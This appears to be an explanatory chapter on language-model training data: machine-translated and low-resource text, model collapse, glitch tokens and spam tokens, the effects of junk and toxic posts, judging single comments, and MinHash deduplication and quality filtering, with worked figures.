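The team found the translations largely through web addresses. If a page's address contains the code for Yiddish and the same site has versions in dozens of other languages, software probably produced all the versions. A second language-identification tool helped pick out the Hebrew, which uses the same script as Yiddish. People then examined hundreds of websites and sampled pages. The figure for machine translation is a minimum, because the address check would miss translations published under ordinary addresses.

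Katz and colleagues built a new collection of 915 million words, 79% of them from scanned books, instead of cleaning mC4. They then trained an existing model further on this collection. It did better than open models of similar size and wrote more natural Yiddish, with fewer of the German-like forms that general models produce. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from cleaner text, because the model also trained on more Yiddish.

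Many of Wikipedia's small editions also contain machine-translated text. Volunteers working on four African-language editions estimated that 40% to 60% of their articles were uncorrected machine translations, according to MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral*. The magazine estimated that in the edition in Inuktitut, an Indigenous language of Canada, more than two thirds of the pages longer than several sentences contained machine-translated passages.

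An audit in *Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* (2026) used page histories and found a lower rate. It flagged articles created with Wikipedia's own translation tool and articles created or mostly edited by accounts with bot-like names. These made up 13.3% of the 889 articles overall, but 41.5% of those in Swahili. The method measures how an article was produced, not whether it is wrong. It flags translations that a fluent speaker has since corrected and misses text pasted in from another translation tool.

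Greenlandic may have little human-written text to offset the machine output. The language has about 60,000 speakers, but only one or two Greenlandic users contributed to its Wikipedia in two decades. A Wikimedia committee accepted a proposal to close the edition. In Meta-Wiki's *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*, a committee member explains that machine-generated text had often been nonsense that could misrepresent the language. Closing the site doesn't remove its articles from earlier crawls.

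Translation can also introduce factual errors into an accurate article. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles* reports that editors restricted some paid contributors after finding AI translations with swapped sources, unsourced sentences and paragraphs based on unrelated material. A language check would miss these errors, so someone has to compare the translation with the original sentence by sentence and check the sources.

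The same contamination can reach the tests that developers use to judge translation systems. Flores, a widely used test, consists of Wikipedia sentences in many languages. In a simulation, *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (2025) had a GPT model process the test sentences and then scored three translation systems on them. Most of the scores rose, and the ranking of the systems could reverse. A developer could therefore see higher scores even though the translations readers receive had not improved.

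### AI text collected as human writing

In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues used the term "model collapse" in *Nature* for what happens when each new model trains on the output of the one before. Rare material disappears first, and average scores may improve while it does. Later the output loses most of its variety and mixes up different concepts. In one experiment, after nine generations, a prompt about the architecture of church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

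Rare material disappears first because of sampling. Suppose one document in 1,000 mentions a certain custom, and a model that copies frequencies exactly generates 1,000 new documents. The chance that none of them mentions the custom is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. In that case, a model trained only on those documents cannot recover the custom.

Common material drifts as well. In the simplest case, each generation estimates an average from M samples of a quantity with variance σ². Every generation adds a fresh error with variance σ²/M, so after n generations the total is nσ²/M. The result changes if developers keep the old data and add to it. The kth batch is then only 1/k of the pool and contributes 1/k² as much variance, which makes the total

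(σ²/M)(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²).

This sum never exceeds 1.65, however many generations follow. After 100 generations, the typical error is 10 times that of the first generation if each batch replaces the last, and 1.3 times if the batches accumulate. The calculation treats σ² as fixed, but in a full model the estimated spread also drifts. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues argued more generally in 2024 that collapse does not occur when generated data accumulate alongside human data.

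The dramatic results therefore depend on conditions that the web as a whole doesn't meet: generated text replaces human text, nobody selects the better output, and little new human writing arrives. A small language comes closer to these conditions than English does, because it may have only a handful of active writers and a Wikipedia that is half machine translation.

Keeping the old data prevents the drift but doesn't remove mistakes. If a model adds a false term to new papers and the next crawl collects them, the term becomes more common even if every human-written document is kept. The most reliable check is the provenance record, because text collected before late 2022 contains little chatbot output. But that date can't be a general cut-off, because it would exclude everything that has happened since.

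### Who and what is missing

No sample of a collection can show what is missing from it. A crawl collects pages, so a person who posts every day is represented far more than one who never writes in public. People without internet access, speakers of languages that exist mainly in speech, and communities that talk in closed groups hardly appear. Some communities have written a great deal, but not online. The 12,300 books in the new Yiddish collection contain more than twice as many words as everything labelled Yiddish in mC4, even counting the pages mislabelled as Yiddish.

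The first Whisper models were trained on about 438,000 hours of English speech with English transcripts. Another 96 languages had 117,000 hours between them, an average of roughly 1,200 each. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* reports that the later large-v3 version had character error rates of about 1% in Spanish, Italian and Dutch, but 181% in Amharic, 158% in Khmer and 144% in Somali. A rate above 100% means the transcript has more errors than the correct text has characters. The amount of training data probably explains much of the gap, though the languages also differ in script and recording quality.

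A single average can conceal these differences. The median error rate across the 58 languages was 7.5%, which seems acceptable, but the mean was 30.5% because transcription failed completely in a few languages. English results were even less informative. A second Malay version of Whisper matched large-v3 in English, with 3.5% of words wrong, but had a character error rate of 105% in the typical language. Checkers should therefore report results for each group and look at the worst first.

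Collections can also leave out whole situations. Speech collections, for example, usually contain only clips cut to the moments when somebody is talking. In the same paper, a search for clips that made Whisper invent or endlessly repeat text found them in 0.41% of GigaSpeech, which has podcasts and YouTube videos cut in this way, and in 54.7% of AudioSet, which has uncut YouTube audio. A developer who tested only on GigaSpeech would conclude that the fault was rare.

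To find gaps, a checker has to compare the collection with an independent list, such as a census of speakers, a library catalogue or a record of the places where people will use the system. Filling a gap with machine translation makes the collection look balanced but adds the kind of text the Yiddish audit had to exclude. Licensed books, radio archives or paid contributors cost more but supply what is missing.

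### Repairing the text without deleting it

For scans and web pages, repair means extracting the text again from the original:

1. Run two extractors on the same few hundred pages and compare the results. They should work in different ways, since two that share a design may share their mistakes. TrOCR and Qwen make a useful pair, because a word that one has modernised and the other has kept will show up as a difference.
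2. Test the reading order separately. Have people mark the correct sequence of lines on pages with columns, tables, footnotes and sidebars, then count how many joins the software gets right. Two extractors that both read across the columns will agree with each other and both be wrong.
3. Check the language of each passage with two identifiers. A page can have a menu in one language and an article in another, and closely related languages need a speaker to decide.
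4. Search for impossible phrases. Known ones are easy to find: the Problematic Paper Screener, an automated tool, checks 130 million scientific articles every week for suspicious wording. To find unknown ones, list word pairs that occur in the scans of a field but never in its digital-born texts, and compare them with the page images.
5. Extract the affected pages again with a method that passed the earlier tests, and use the provenance record to find every other page that went through the faulty version. Then draw a fresh sample.

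Deleting every document listed in the fourth step would remove some that are worth keeping. Snoswell and colleagues point out that a filter for "vegetative electron microscopy" would also remove their own article explaining the mistake. It would also discard the two 1950s papers, whose only fault is the order of some lines in a digital copy.

Incomplete deletion can leave the collection worse than before. For example, a collection might contain 30 documents with the phrase: 2 bad scans, 22 papers that use it as a real term and 6 articles that explain the error. A filter for the exact wording removes 26 of them, including all 6 articles, because they quote the phrase exactly. It misses 4 papers that split the phrase across a line break or use the word "microscope". Documents that explain the error fall from a fifth of the total to none, and the 4 remaining papers all use the phrase as a real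 term.

Re-extracting the text of the two scans restores two sound papers about bacterial cell walls. The explanatory articles can stay as they are. The 22 papers need to be checked individually, and a checker can replace a corrected paper with its new version, exclude a retracted one, and attach a note to the others. A model trained on the repaired scans is more likely to continue a snippet of the 1959 paper with "cell wall", and the explanatory articles help it answer a user who asks what vegetative electron microscopy is.

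## Unusual user comments in training text: what to keep and what to remove

Extracting a page again can repair a bad scan, but an odd comment is usually exactly what its writer posted, so the checker has to decide what to do with the comment itself. This is hard for atypical comments, which differ from most others on their subject and may be jokes, spam, mistakes or rare but true reports.

Hostile users skewed the output of Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016. With the South Korean chatbot Iruda, the problem was in the training text. Its developer, Scatter Lab, had trained it on private messages from users of a dating-advice app, which their writers had never meant for the public. Scatter Lab withdrew Iruda in January 2021, a few weeks after launch, when it made hateful remarks about lesbians and disabled people.

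### How user names became glitch tokens

The best-documented damage from odd comments came from a forum where users post only to count. Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, asked a version of GPT-3 to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary. It repeated the vast majority correctly, but some requests produced bizarre answers from GPT-3 or ChatGPT. ChatGPT repeated "SolidGoldMagikarp" as "distribute" and "TheNitromeFan" as "182". GPT-3 responded to "StreamerBot" with "You're a jerk." Further tests left 374 problem tokens, and the researchers called about 133 of them "truly weird". These tokens soon became known as glitch tokens.

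SolidGoldMagikarp and TheNitromeFan are the names of Reddit users. Readers who commented on *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* traced them to r/counting, a forum whose members post ever-larger whole numbers, and worked out a likely sequence of events:

1. Before training a model, the developer runs a program over a sample of text to choose the tokens. The usual method, byte-pair encoding, starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the neighbouring pair that occurs most often, until the vocabulary is full. Any string that is frequent enough becomes one token, whatever it means.
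2. The most active counters were extremely frequent. One of them, davidjl123, made 163,477 posts in the forum, according to the programmer Willison, in *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"*. Several of these names, or parts of them, became tokens.
3. OpenAI then trained the model on more carefully selected text, which seems to have left out most of the counting.
4. Inside the model, each token has a vector, a list of numbers that training adjusts. In models with separate vectors for reading and writing, a token's reading vector changes meaningfully only when the token appears in the text. The vectors for the user names therefore stayed close to their starting values. The model also learned never to write these tokens, because they were never the correct next token.
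5. When a user types one of the names, the model receives a vector with almost no usable information and responds as if the user had written something else.

OpenAI has not published the files involved, so the second and third steps are inferences. The names may have come from copies of the forum's leaderboard rather than the comments themselves. One reader found such a list on the code-sharing site GitHub, and *SolidGoldMagikarp III*, a follow-up on the tokens' origins, also points to the leaderboard. Other glitch tokens came from online shops and game logs. Three come from an ice-cream chain's promotion in a Japanese mobile game.

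Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, tested the general mechanism. In OLMo, a model with public training data, each token's vector closely reflected how often the token had appeared in training. They also tested about 1,000 suspicious tokens in each of several models that shared a vocabulary or had one of similar size. They confirmed 49 and 67 in two sizes of GPT-2, and 103 in Microsoft's Phi-2, which uses GPT-2's vocabulary but was trained on different text. GPT-NeoX, whose developers used the same text collection for the vocabulary and the training, had only 10. SolidGoldMagikarp was among the confirmed tokens in Phi-2 but not in GPT-2.

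Their method of finding such tokens needs access to the model's vectors. If the model has separate reading vectors, it looks for unusually short ones. If the same vectors serve for reading and writing, it compares each token's vector v with u, the average vector of tokens known to be unused, by calculating

1 − (v · u) / (|v| |u|).

The result is close to 0 when the two vectors point in the same direction. The researchers then tried to make the model write each of the most suspicious 2% of tokens, and counted a token as confirmed if the model still gave it a probability below 1%. Confirmed tokens typically made up between 0.1% and 1% of a vocabulary.

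Cleaning can cause this fault if a filter removes a forum from the training text after the vocabulary is fixed. Developers can avoid it by filtering the text before they build the vocabulary and train the model, then counting how often each token occurs in the final text and dropping those that hardly appear. For models already trained, *GlitchPatch* (2026) proposes splitting the affected text into different tokens, which leaves the model's parameters unchanged.

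### Spam among GPT-4o's Chinese tokens

OpenAI built a new vocabulary for GPT-4o, released in May 2024. More than 90 of its 100 longest Chinese tokens came from spam websites, according to an MIT Technology Review report quoted in Language Log's *OpenAI's Chinese problem*. These tokens included phrases such as "Beijing race car betting". The figure describes only the longest tokens, so the blog is wrong to say that such phrases made up 90% of the language used for training.

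Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, had specialists label the tokens of more than two Chinese characters. The specialists classed 773 as polluted, including 459 about online gambling and 219 with sexual content. The polluted share is less certain, because the paper's table gives 46.6% of the long tokens but its abstract puts gambling and pornography together at just over 23%.

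GPT-4o correctly explained 43.7% of the polluted tokens, compared with 88.0% of normal ones. It could repeat 54.2% of the polluted tokens and 96.0% of the normal ones. GPT-4 Turbo, whose older vocabulary contains none of these polluted tokens, repeated every phrase, presumably because it split each one into several familiar pieces. OpenAI kept the new vocabulary for later models, including GPT-5. Chinese developers' vocabularies had far fewer polluted tokens, with 48 in Qwen's and 17 in DeepSeek's.

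Outsiders can also infer something about the training text from the vocabulary. Byte-pair encoding tends to merge frequent strings early, so a token's position in the list roughly indicates its frequency. From the position of one actress's name, Zhang and colleagues estimated that related pages made up about 0.5% of GPT-4o's Chinese training data. This estimate is rough, and OpenAI has published nothing that would confirm it.

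Researchers found an otherwise normal news page in the web collection mC4 that repeated one gambling phrase 67 times, mostly at the top and bottom. Deleting only those lines, rather than the whole page, would keep the article. Similarly, deleting only the spam replies would keep a useful discussion. The AI Incident Database classes the GPT-4o case as unintentional, which makes it contamination rather than poisoning.

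### Junk posts, toxic posts and two results that seem to conflict

A vocabulary fault affects particular strings. Two experiments from 2025 tested whether poor-quality comments change a model's behaviour more generally, and their titles suggest opposite answers.

In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) continued training four finished chat models on posts from X, formerly Twitter. Their "junk" posts had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes. The control posts had more than 100 tokens and no such reactions. Each set contained 1.22 million tokens. The researchers then gave all the models the same short round of fine-tuning on general instructions.

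The most sensitive model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, originally scored 77.2% on hard school science questions answered with written reasoning. Its score fell to 72.1% after the control posts and 57.2% after the junk posts. In most of its wrong answers, it had skipped the reasoning altogether. Its score on finding and combining information in long texts fell from 93.9 to 89.7 after the control posts and 71.0 after the junk posts. Qwen3, with 4 billion parameters, lost much less, scoring 90.3% on the science questions after the control posts and 86.4% after the junk posts.

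Repetition does not explain the damage, because the junk contained fewer exact duplicates (5.1%) than the control posts (14.1%). Length explains only part of it. When the researchers selected posts by popularity alone, the difference on the science questions was 16.6 percentage points, compared with 10.0 when they selected by length alone. Neither popularity nor length shows whether a post is true. When another model sorted the posts by quality, pure junk lowered Llama's score to 67.7%, but a mixture containing one-fifth good posts caused no loss.

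Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with about 1 billion parameters from scratch for *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They kept about 20 billion tokens of filtered web text constant and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive language, in steps from 0% to 25%. Before any correction, the output of the model trained with 10% 4chan text scored 49.5 out of 100 for toxicity on one test, compared with 41.4 for the clean model, which had no 4chan text. The researchers then steered the models by shifting their internal activity away from a direction associated with toxicity. Weak steering lowered the score to 36.3 in the clean model and to 16.3 in the model with 10% 4chan text.

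Li and colleagues explain this by how clearly a model represents toxicity. Features of text correspond to directions inside a model, and when there are more features than dimensions, some directions have to overlap. They define the entanglement of feature i as

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other features j,

where each v is a direction of length 1. A value of 0 means that a feature overlaps with no other, so steering along it disturbs nothing else. In a toy model, entanglement fell as the feature's share of the training data rose. In the language model, simple classifiers that read its internal activity recognised toxic text more accurately after training with 4chan posts. The benefit had limits. Steered toxicity was lowest at about 10% and rose again with more 4chan text, and strong steering made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

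| | Xing and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Finished chat models | An untrained model |
| Share of bad text | Up to 100% of the added stage | Up to 25%, alongside clean text |
| Later correction | Mainly general training | Mainly methods aimed at toxicity |
| Main measures | Reasoning and use of long texts | Toxicity of the output |

The total amount of bad text can't explain the difference. With 4chan posts as 10% of its training data, Li's model was trained on about 2 billion tokens of them, more than a thousand times as many as in Xing's junk set. But these were mixed with about nine times as much clean text, whereas Xing's models were trained only on junk at the end of their pretraining. When junk made up only 20% of the mixture, Llama scored 71.2% on the science questions, almost as high as after training on the control posts. Making smaller adjustments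 at each training step also prevented most of the damage.

Later training also affects how much harm bad text does. When Xing and colleagues increased the general fine-tuning from 5,000 to 50,000 examples, Llama still finished 17.3 points below its original score on the science questions. General fine-tuning also did little to reduce toxicity in the other experiment, where the clean model scored 39.3 and the model trained with 10% 4chan text scored 37.6. Training on preference data did much more for the 4chan model, which scored 27.5, compared with 38.9 for the clean model. Bad text therefore seems least harmful when it is a small part of a large mixture and the developer later trains against the specific fault.

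That condition is hard to meet for false statements. Toxic posts have features in common, so one correction can reduce toxicity on many subjects. A wrong opening year for a bridge looks just like a right one, so there may be no general direction to steer the model away from. The 4chan result supports keeping some abusive text under controlled conditions, but not factual errors.

### Judging a single comment

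Suppose a checker finds this comment under a review of a stomach medicine: "Two days of this and my tongue went black." The comment could be a joke, an attack on the brand or a report of a real side effect.

The checker should first read the surrounding thread on the original page, because page extraction often separates a reply from the post it answers. The thread may show that the writer was answering a question about side effects, or that everyone was competing to invent the worst one. A later reply may also correct the comment, in which case the exchange is worth more than either comment alone.

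A commenter's other posts help to separate spam and jokes from real experience. An account that criticises the same brand in forty threads is probably running a campaign, and one that posts absurd medical stories every day is probably joking. A new account is weak evidence of either, because someone with an unusual side effect may join a forum just to report it.

Next, the checker searches for copies and paraphrases, because ten identical sentences from one afternoon probably have a single origin and should count as one report. If ten people describe a black tongue in their own words over several years, their reports support one another.

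The checker can settle this case from reliable sources, since medicines that contain bismuth subsalicylate can temporarily and harmlessly darken the tongue, and their labels carry a warning about it. For many other comments, the checker will find no mention of the claim in such sources. That absence doesn't contradict the claim, because patients sometimes report a new medicine's side effects before the manufacturer adds them to the label.

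The checker then has four options. The first is to keep the comment unchanged, which is right when the comment is confirmed, or when it is plausible and could do little harm. The black-tongue comment meets this standard.

Labelling suits comments that are useful but misleading on their own, such as a joke that readers often take seriously. The checker adds a short note, such as "joke" or "unconfirmed report", and the model trains on the text and the note together. Li and colleagues tested this idea by marking each training text as toxic or non-toxic, then asking the model for non-toxic text. The toxicity score fell from 41.4 to 19.0 on one test but only from 31.2 to 30.1 on another. Notes about jokes or doubtful facts might work better or worse than these toxicity labels.

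Down-weighting means training the model on some texts less often than on others. In the bridge example, if each of the 5 documents with the wrong year counted one fifth as much as each of the 15 others, the probability of that year would fall from 25% to about 6%. The developers of the Dutch model GPT-NL apply a version of this to whole collections, generally repeating those with a high risk rating less often during training (van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues, 2026, *GPT-NL Public Corpus*).

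The checker should remove spam, posts without content, private information about others, and dangerous claims that no one in the thread corrects. The checker should also record the reason, so that someone can restore the text if the decision was wrong.

Judging 1,000 comments at five minutes each takes 83 hours, so detailed checks make sense mainly for subjects where an error could injure someone and for samples that represent a larger group. Reviewers can sometimes make one decision for a whole forum. For example, they can see that davidjl123's 163,477 posts are numbers without reading them all.

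### Rare comments are not always false

Because people can read so few comments, developers use software to select the ones that look odd. A common measure is perplexity, which shows how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of N tokens it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th token before seeing it. If every token had a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. Garbled scans and random characters score high, but so do dialect, unusual spelling and new technical terms.

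A fluent falsehood barely changes a comment's perplexity. In a 20-token comment about the bridge, the model might give the correct year a probability of 30% and the wrong one 1%. If the other tokens' probabilities stay the same, the wrong year multiplies the perplexity by 30^(1/20), or about 1.19. Differences in writing style can easily change perplexity by more than 19%. If the model had already learned the wrong year, the true comment would have the higher perplexity. A perplexity filter would also keep much of r/counting, because each number is easy to predict from the one before.

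Other detectors turn each comment into a vector, so that comments with similar content are close together, and flag those far from their nearest neighbours. This can find a cake recipe in a discussion of car repairs. But a hundred copies of an advertisement are at distance zero from one another, so they look normal, while a single patient's report of an unusual side effect stands out. Keeping only one of the copies before measuring distances helps. The choice of comparison group also matters, since a report of a black tongue is far from comments about price and taste but close to other reports of side effects.

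Both methods measure how unusual a comment is, and truth is a separate question. If fifteen people copy a mistake and one person corrects it, the correction is the outlier. Van Oort and colleagues describe a similar problem with language filters, which may score dialects as "less Dutch" and remove them. For each collection, their team looks at examples near the cut-off and adjusts the filter before running it on everything. A developer can use perplexity and distance in the same way, to choose what people should read, without letting the score decide alone. (Classifiers that rate whole documents for quality raise related problems of their own.)

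### Why most flags can be wrong

Even an accurate detector makes many mistakes when it searches for something rare. Suppose 1,000 of a million comments are bad, and a detector is right 95% of the time on both good and bad ones. It would flag 950 bad comments and 49,950 good ones, so about 98% of the comments it flagged would be good.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad comments | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
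| Sound comments | 49,950 | 949,050 | 999,000 |
| Total | 50,900 | 949,100 | 1,000,000 |

Only 950 of the 50,900 flags, or 1.9%, are correct. Good comments outnumber bad ones by 999 to 1, so wrongly flagging 5% of them produces far more flags than there are bad comments. Reading all the flagged comments at half a minute each would take 424 hours.

Real detectors may do worse. Xing and colleagues compared a model's judgements of junk and quality with those of three human annotators, and the model agreed with the annotators on 76% of posts. If a detector correctly classified 76% of the bad comments and 76% of the sound ones in this example, it would flag 760 bad comments and 239,760 sound ones, so about 0.3% of the flagged comments would be bad.

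Deleting everything that the 95% detector flags would remove about 5% of the sound comments. A detector that looks for unusual text would pick out the unusual ones, such as reports of rare side effects, comments in minority dialects and corrections of popular mistakes, and the collection would lose much of what only those comments contained. Losing a random 5% of the sound comments might hardly matter.

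A second check can help if it uses different information. If it were also 95% accurate and its errors were independent of the detector's, it would keep about 903 of the correct flags and 2,498 of the wrong ones, so roughly 27% of the remaining flags would be right. Searching for copies or checking the account's history might come close to this. Another language model trained on similar web text probably wouldn't, because it would assign low probability to the same dialects and rare terms.

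Searching where bad comments are common is even more effective. If 100 of 1,000 comments on a suspicious board are bad, the same detector flags 95 of them and 45 good ones, so 68% of its flags are correct. This is a reason to start with the boards and topics that sampling has already shown to be poor.

### Leaving forums out altogether

A developer can avoid most of these decisions by not collecting forum text. GPT-NL's public collection leaves out Reddit and nearly all of Common Crawl. Van Oort and colleagues say such sources are rich in information but may contain discriminatory, offensive or outdated opinions. Copyright was an equally important reason. The team accepted only material whose owners had explicitly allowed commercial use, which ruled out even Wikipedia because of its licence conditions. Of 2.8 billion tokens of Dutch web pages that seemed to have an open licence, about 40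 million remained after strict checks.

The resulting collection has few stray jokes but an official tone. Municipal council documents supply 39% of its 36.4 billion Dutch tokens, and court rulings, government announcements and old books supply much of the rest. To include a wider range of authors, the team added machine translations of YouTube transcripts, which make up 17% of the Dutch text. These restore everyday subjects, but their Dutch wording comes from a translation system rather than from Dutch speakers.

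Van Oort and colleagues acknowledge that the collection contains less recent information about the world than collections based on web crawls. They partly made up for this with about 25 billion more Dutch tokens, which they licensed from news publishers and other partners and can't publish. News articles and council minutes are still unlikely to explain how to free a jammed washing-machine door or what a new medicine did to one person's tongue, which people write about mainly in forums. The paper doesn't compare models trained with and without forum text, so the size of this loss is unknown.

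Excluding forums doesn't remove all offensive material either. The Dutch archives contain a lot of harmful language, but the team kept them for their historical value. Losing the knowledge in forums matters less for GPT-NL than for a general chatbot, because its developers intend it mainly to interpret documents that another system supplies. If that system searches the live web, user comments can still reach the answer.

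Selecting individual boards is a reasonable compromise for developers who need everyday knowledge. They can keep a repair forum at full weight if its members report whether the advice worked, give less weight to a board with many unconfirmed claims, and remove a counting board, provided they also remove it from the sample used to build the vocabulary.

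## Removing duplicates and low-quality text, and the bias this can add

Developers can choose a few forums by hand, but they use software to filter the bulk of a web crawl, and it discards most of the text. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report from the American research institute Ai2, describes this filtering in unusual detail for Dolma 3, the open collection the institute used to train its Olmo 3 models. The team started with 252.6 billion web documents that Common Crawl had gathered between 2013 and 2024. About 3.15 billion documents, counting repeats, went into the final training mix, just over 1% of the starting number.

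### What each step removes

Most of the rules follow the pipeline that Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, built for comparing training sets. The list of blocked addresses comes partly from FineWeb, a collection of 15 trillion tokens that *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes. After extracting the text from each page, where the faults described earlier can creep in, the Dolma 3 team ran these steps:

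| Step | Target | Share removed |
|---|---|---|
| Address list | Known spam and adult sites | 0.9% of all pages |
| Length | Very short or very long pages | 40.4% of all pages |
| Symbols | Pages with too few letters | 22.1% of all pages |
| Repetition | Pages that repeat their own text | 12.5% of all pages |
| Lines | Pages left nearly empty without phrases such as "items in cart" | 2.8% of all pages |
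| Language | Pages that don't seem to be in English | 2.4% of all pages |
| Sentences | Pages with under five sentences or many odd ones | 3.7% of all pages |
| Exact copies | All but one copy of each text | 67% of the remaining pages |
| Near copies | All but the newest version | 23% of the remaining pages |
| Repeated passages | Long strings that occur elsewhere | 14% of the remaining text |
| Quality score | The lowest-scoring pages in each topic | 40% of each topic |

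The early rules are simple counts. *DeGenTWeb* (2026) lists the limits used for the first Dolma collection. A document failed if its median word had fewer than 3 or more than 10 letters, if it had more than one symbol for every ten words, or if over 30% of its lines ended in an ellipsis. These limits catch menus and garbled scans, but also posts by people who end every line with three dots. Some rules remove very little text. In the March 2026 collection that *FLUX* (2026) describes, the repetition rules removed 4.57% of the tokens and the ellipsis rule 0.13%, while a rule about parentheses caught 323 documents.

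The share of text that a step removes depends on what ran before it, so a table of removals can't show which filter a developer could do without. The English filter removed only 2.4% of pages from Dolma 3, probably because the rules about letters and length had already discarded most pages in other languages. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) ran a similar filter by itself on a raw sample of Common Crawl, and only 28.2% of the tokens remained.

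The share of duplicates also depends on where the pages come from. The Portuguese collection in *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026) draws on 71 collections from a national web archive. Text extraction cut it from 3.44 billion entries to 1.65 billion, and the rules cut it to 731 million. Deduplication then removed four fifths of those, leaving 148 million, presumably because an archive saves the same pages repeatedly. In *SomaliWeb v1* (2026), exact copies made up 17.3% of one web collection, 5.5% of another and 0.2% of the Somali Wikipedia.

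### How MinHash finds near copies

To find exact copies, a program computes a hash of each text and keeps one document per hash. Even a new date in the footer changes the hash, so near copies need another method. Most developers use MinHash, which works like this:

1. Split each document into overlapping sequences of, say, five words. An article of 200 words gives 196 sequences.
2. Define the similarity s of two documents as the number of sequences they share, divided by the number of different sequences in the two together. If someone copies the article and changes one word in the middle, five sequences differ in each version. The two then share 191 of 201 sequences, so s = 0.95.
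3. Use a hash function to give every sequence a number that looks random, and keep only the smallest number from each document. The smallest of the 201 numbers is equally likely to belong to any sequence. The two documents have the same minimum exactly when that sequence is one they share, so the chance of agreement is s.
4. Repeat this with 112 different hash functions, so that 112 numbers represent each document, whatever its length.
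5. Divide the numbers into 14 groups of 8, and treat two documents as a match if all 8 numbers agree in at least one group.

The chance that all 8 numbers in a group agree is s⁸. The chance that this fails in every one of the 14 groups is (1 − s⁸)¹⁴, so the program matches the documents with probability

1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴.

At s = 0.8, s⁸ is 0.168 and 0.832¹⁴ is 0.076, which gives a probability of about 92%.

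The groups also make the search feasible. Dolma 3 still had 12.7 billion documents at this stage, or about 8 × 10¹⁹ pairs, which is too many to compare. The program puts documents with the same 8 numbers into the same bucket and looks for matches only within each bucket.

Hugging Face, the company that made FineWeb, chose 14 groups of 8, and the Turkish pipeline in *MoganBert-TR* (2026) still uses them. Other developers choose differently. Longer groups make each match harder, and more groups give a pair more chances, so using both makes the cut-off sharper but costs more computing. The formula gives these match probabilities for three collections:

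| Similarity | FineWeb (14 groups of 8) | Dolma 3 (26 groups of 11) | RefinedWeb (450 groups of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.6 | 21% | 9% | 2% |
| 0.7 | 56% | 40% | 30% |
| 0.8 | 92% | 90% | 99.5% |
| 0.9 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

### What too low or too high a threshold does

If the similarity threshold is too low, the program merges documents whose small differences matter. For example, leaflets for two strengths of a medicine may share 90% of their text but give different doses. Council minutes and weather reports can be wrongly merged too, because they follow templates. Raising the threshold too far lets lightly edited copies through, so a model trains on any mistakes in them many times.

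In the bridge example, fifteen pages copied a wrong opening year and raised its share from 25% to 57%. If they are near copies of one page, deduplication removes them and the share drops back to 25%. If their authors reworded the text, all fifteen stay. Deduplication can also raise the wrong year's share. Suppose that only the original 20 pages exist, and that 11 of the 15 correct ones carry the same news agency report. Deduplication keeps one of the 11, which leaves five correct pages and five wrong ones, so the wrong year's share rises from 25% to 50%.

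Two versions of an article that differ only in the year have a similarity of about 0.95, so the program will almost certainly keep just one, but it cannot determine which is right. Dolma 3 keeps the version that Common Crawl collected last. This is sensible because publishers correct more pages than they make worse, but it would also keep a page that somebody had just vandalised.

MinHash works poorly on very short texts. A 20-word forum post has 16 five-word sequences, and if one word in the middle is changed, the two versions share only 11 of their 21 distinct sequences. At that similarity, comparing 14 groups of 8 hashes finds the match only about 8% of the time, so a spammer who changes the product name in each short post will mostly escape detection.

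Matches can also form chains. If document A resembles B and B resembles C, a program that removes everything in the chain may delete C even though C has little in common with A. The Dolma 3 team therefore used MinHash only to find candidate duplicates and then checked them more strictly. In groups of fewer than 500 documents, it compared every pair directly.

Developers also have to decide how widely to search for copies. FineWeb's developers removed copies within each of its 96 crawls but not between them, so a page that stayed online unchanged could appear up to 96 times. Dolma 3 removes exact copies across all its crawls. This discards some useful information, because earlier research cited in *Olmo 3* found that heavily copied documents tend to be slightly better than average. The Dolma 3 team compensated by repeating the documents that scored highest for quality.

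### How a quality classifier is trained

*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method for filtering out low-quality text. The developer picks a small set of "good" documents and an equally large random sample from the crawl, and converts each document into a list of numbers. The developer then trains a simple classifier to tell the two sets apart, uses it to score every document in the crawl, and keeps the highest-scoring share.

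If a kind of document makes up a fraction g of the good set and w of the crawl, a perfect classifier would give it the score

g / (g + w).

Suppose that clear question-and-answer pages make up 2% of the good set and 0.1% of the crawl, and so score 0.95. If accurate repair advice in a regional dialect makes up 0.01% of the good set and 0.1% of the crawl, it scores 0.09. The advice scores low because the person who assembled the good set included very little of it, not because anyone judged it to be bad.

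*Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) explains that the good examples for the DataComp-LM classifier came from OpenHermes 2.5, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, and from the top-voted answers on a Reddit forum where users explain things as if to a five-year-old. Dolma 3 added two sets of chatbot conversations to these examples. A page therefore scores well if it resembles a helpful answer. Because models wrote many of the examples, the classifier may also favour chatbot text that other websites have published as their own.

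Some developers have people judge the quality of text. *Polish ModernBERT* (2026) uses a classifier trained on 2,520 Polish documents that annotators had marked as high or low quality. This method doesn't depend on American forums and chatbots, but the result still reflects the taste of a few annotators.

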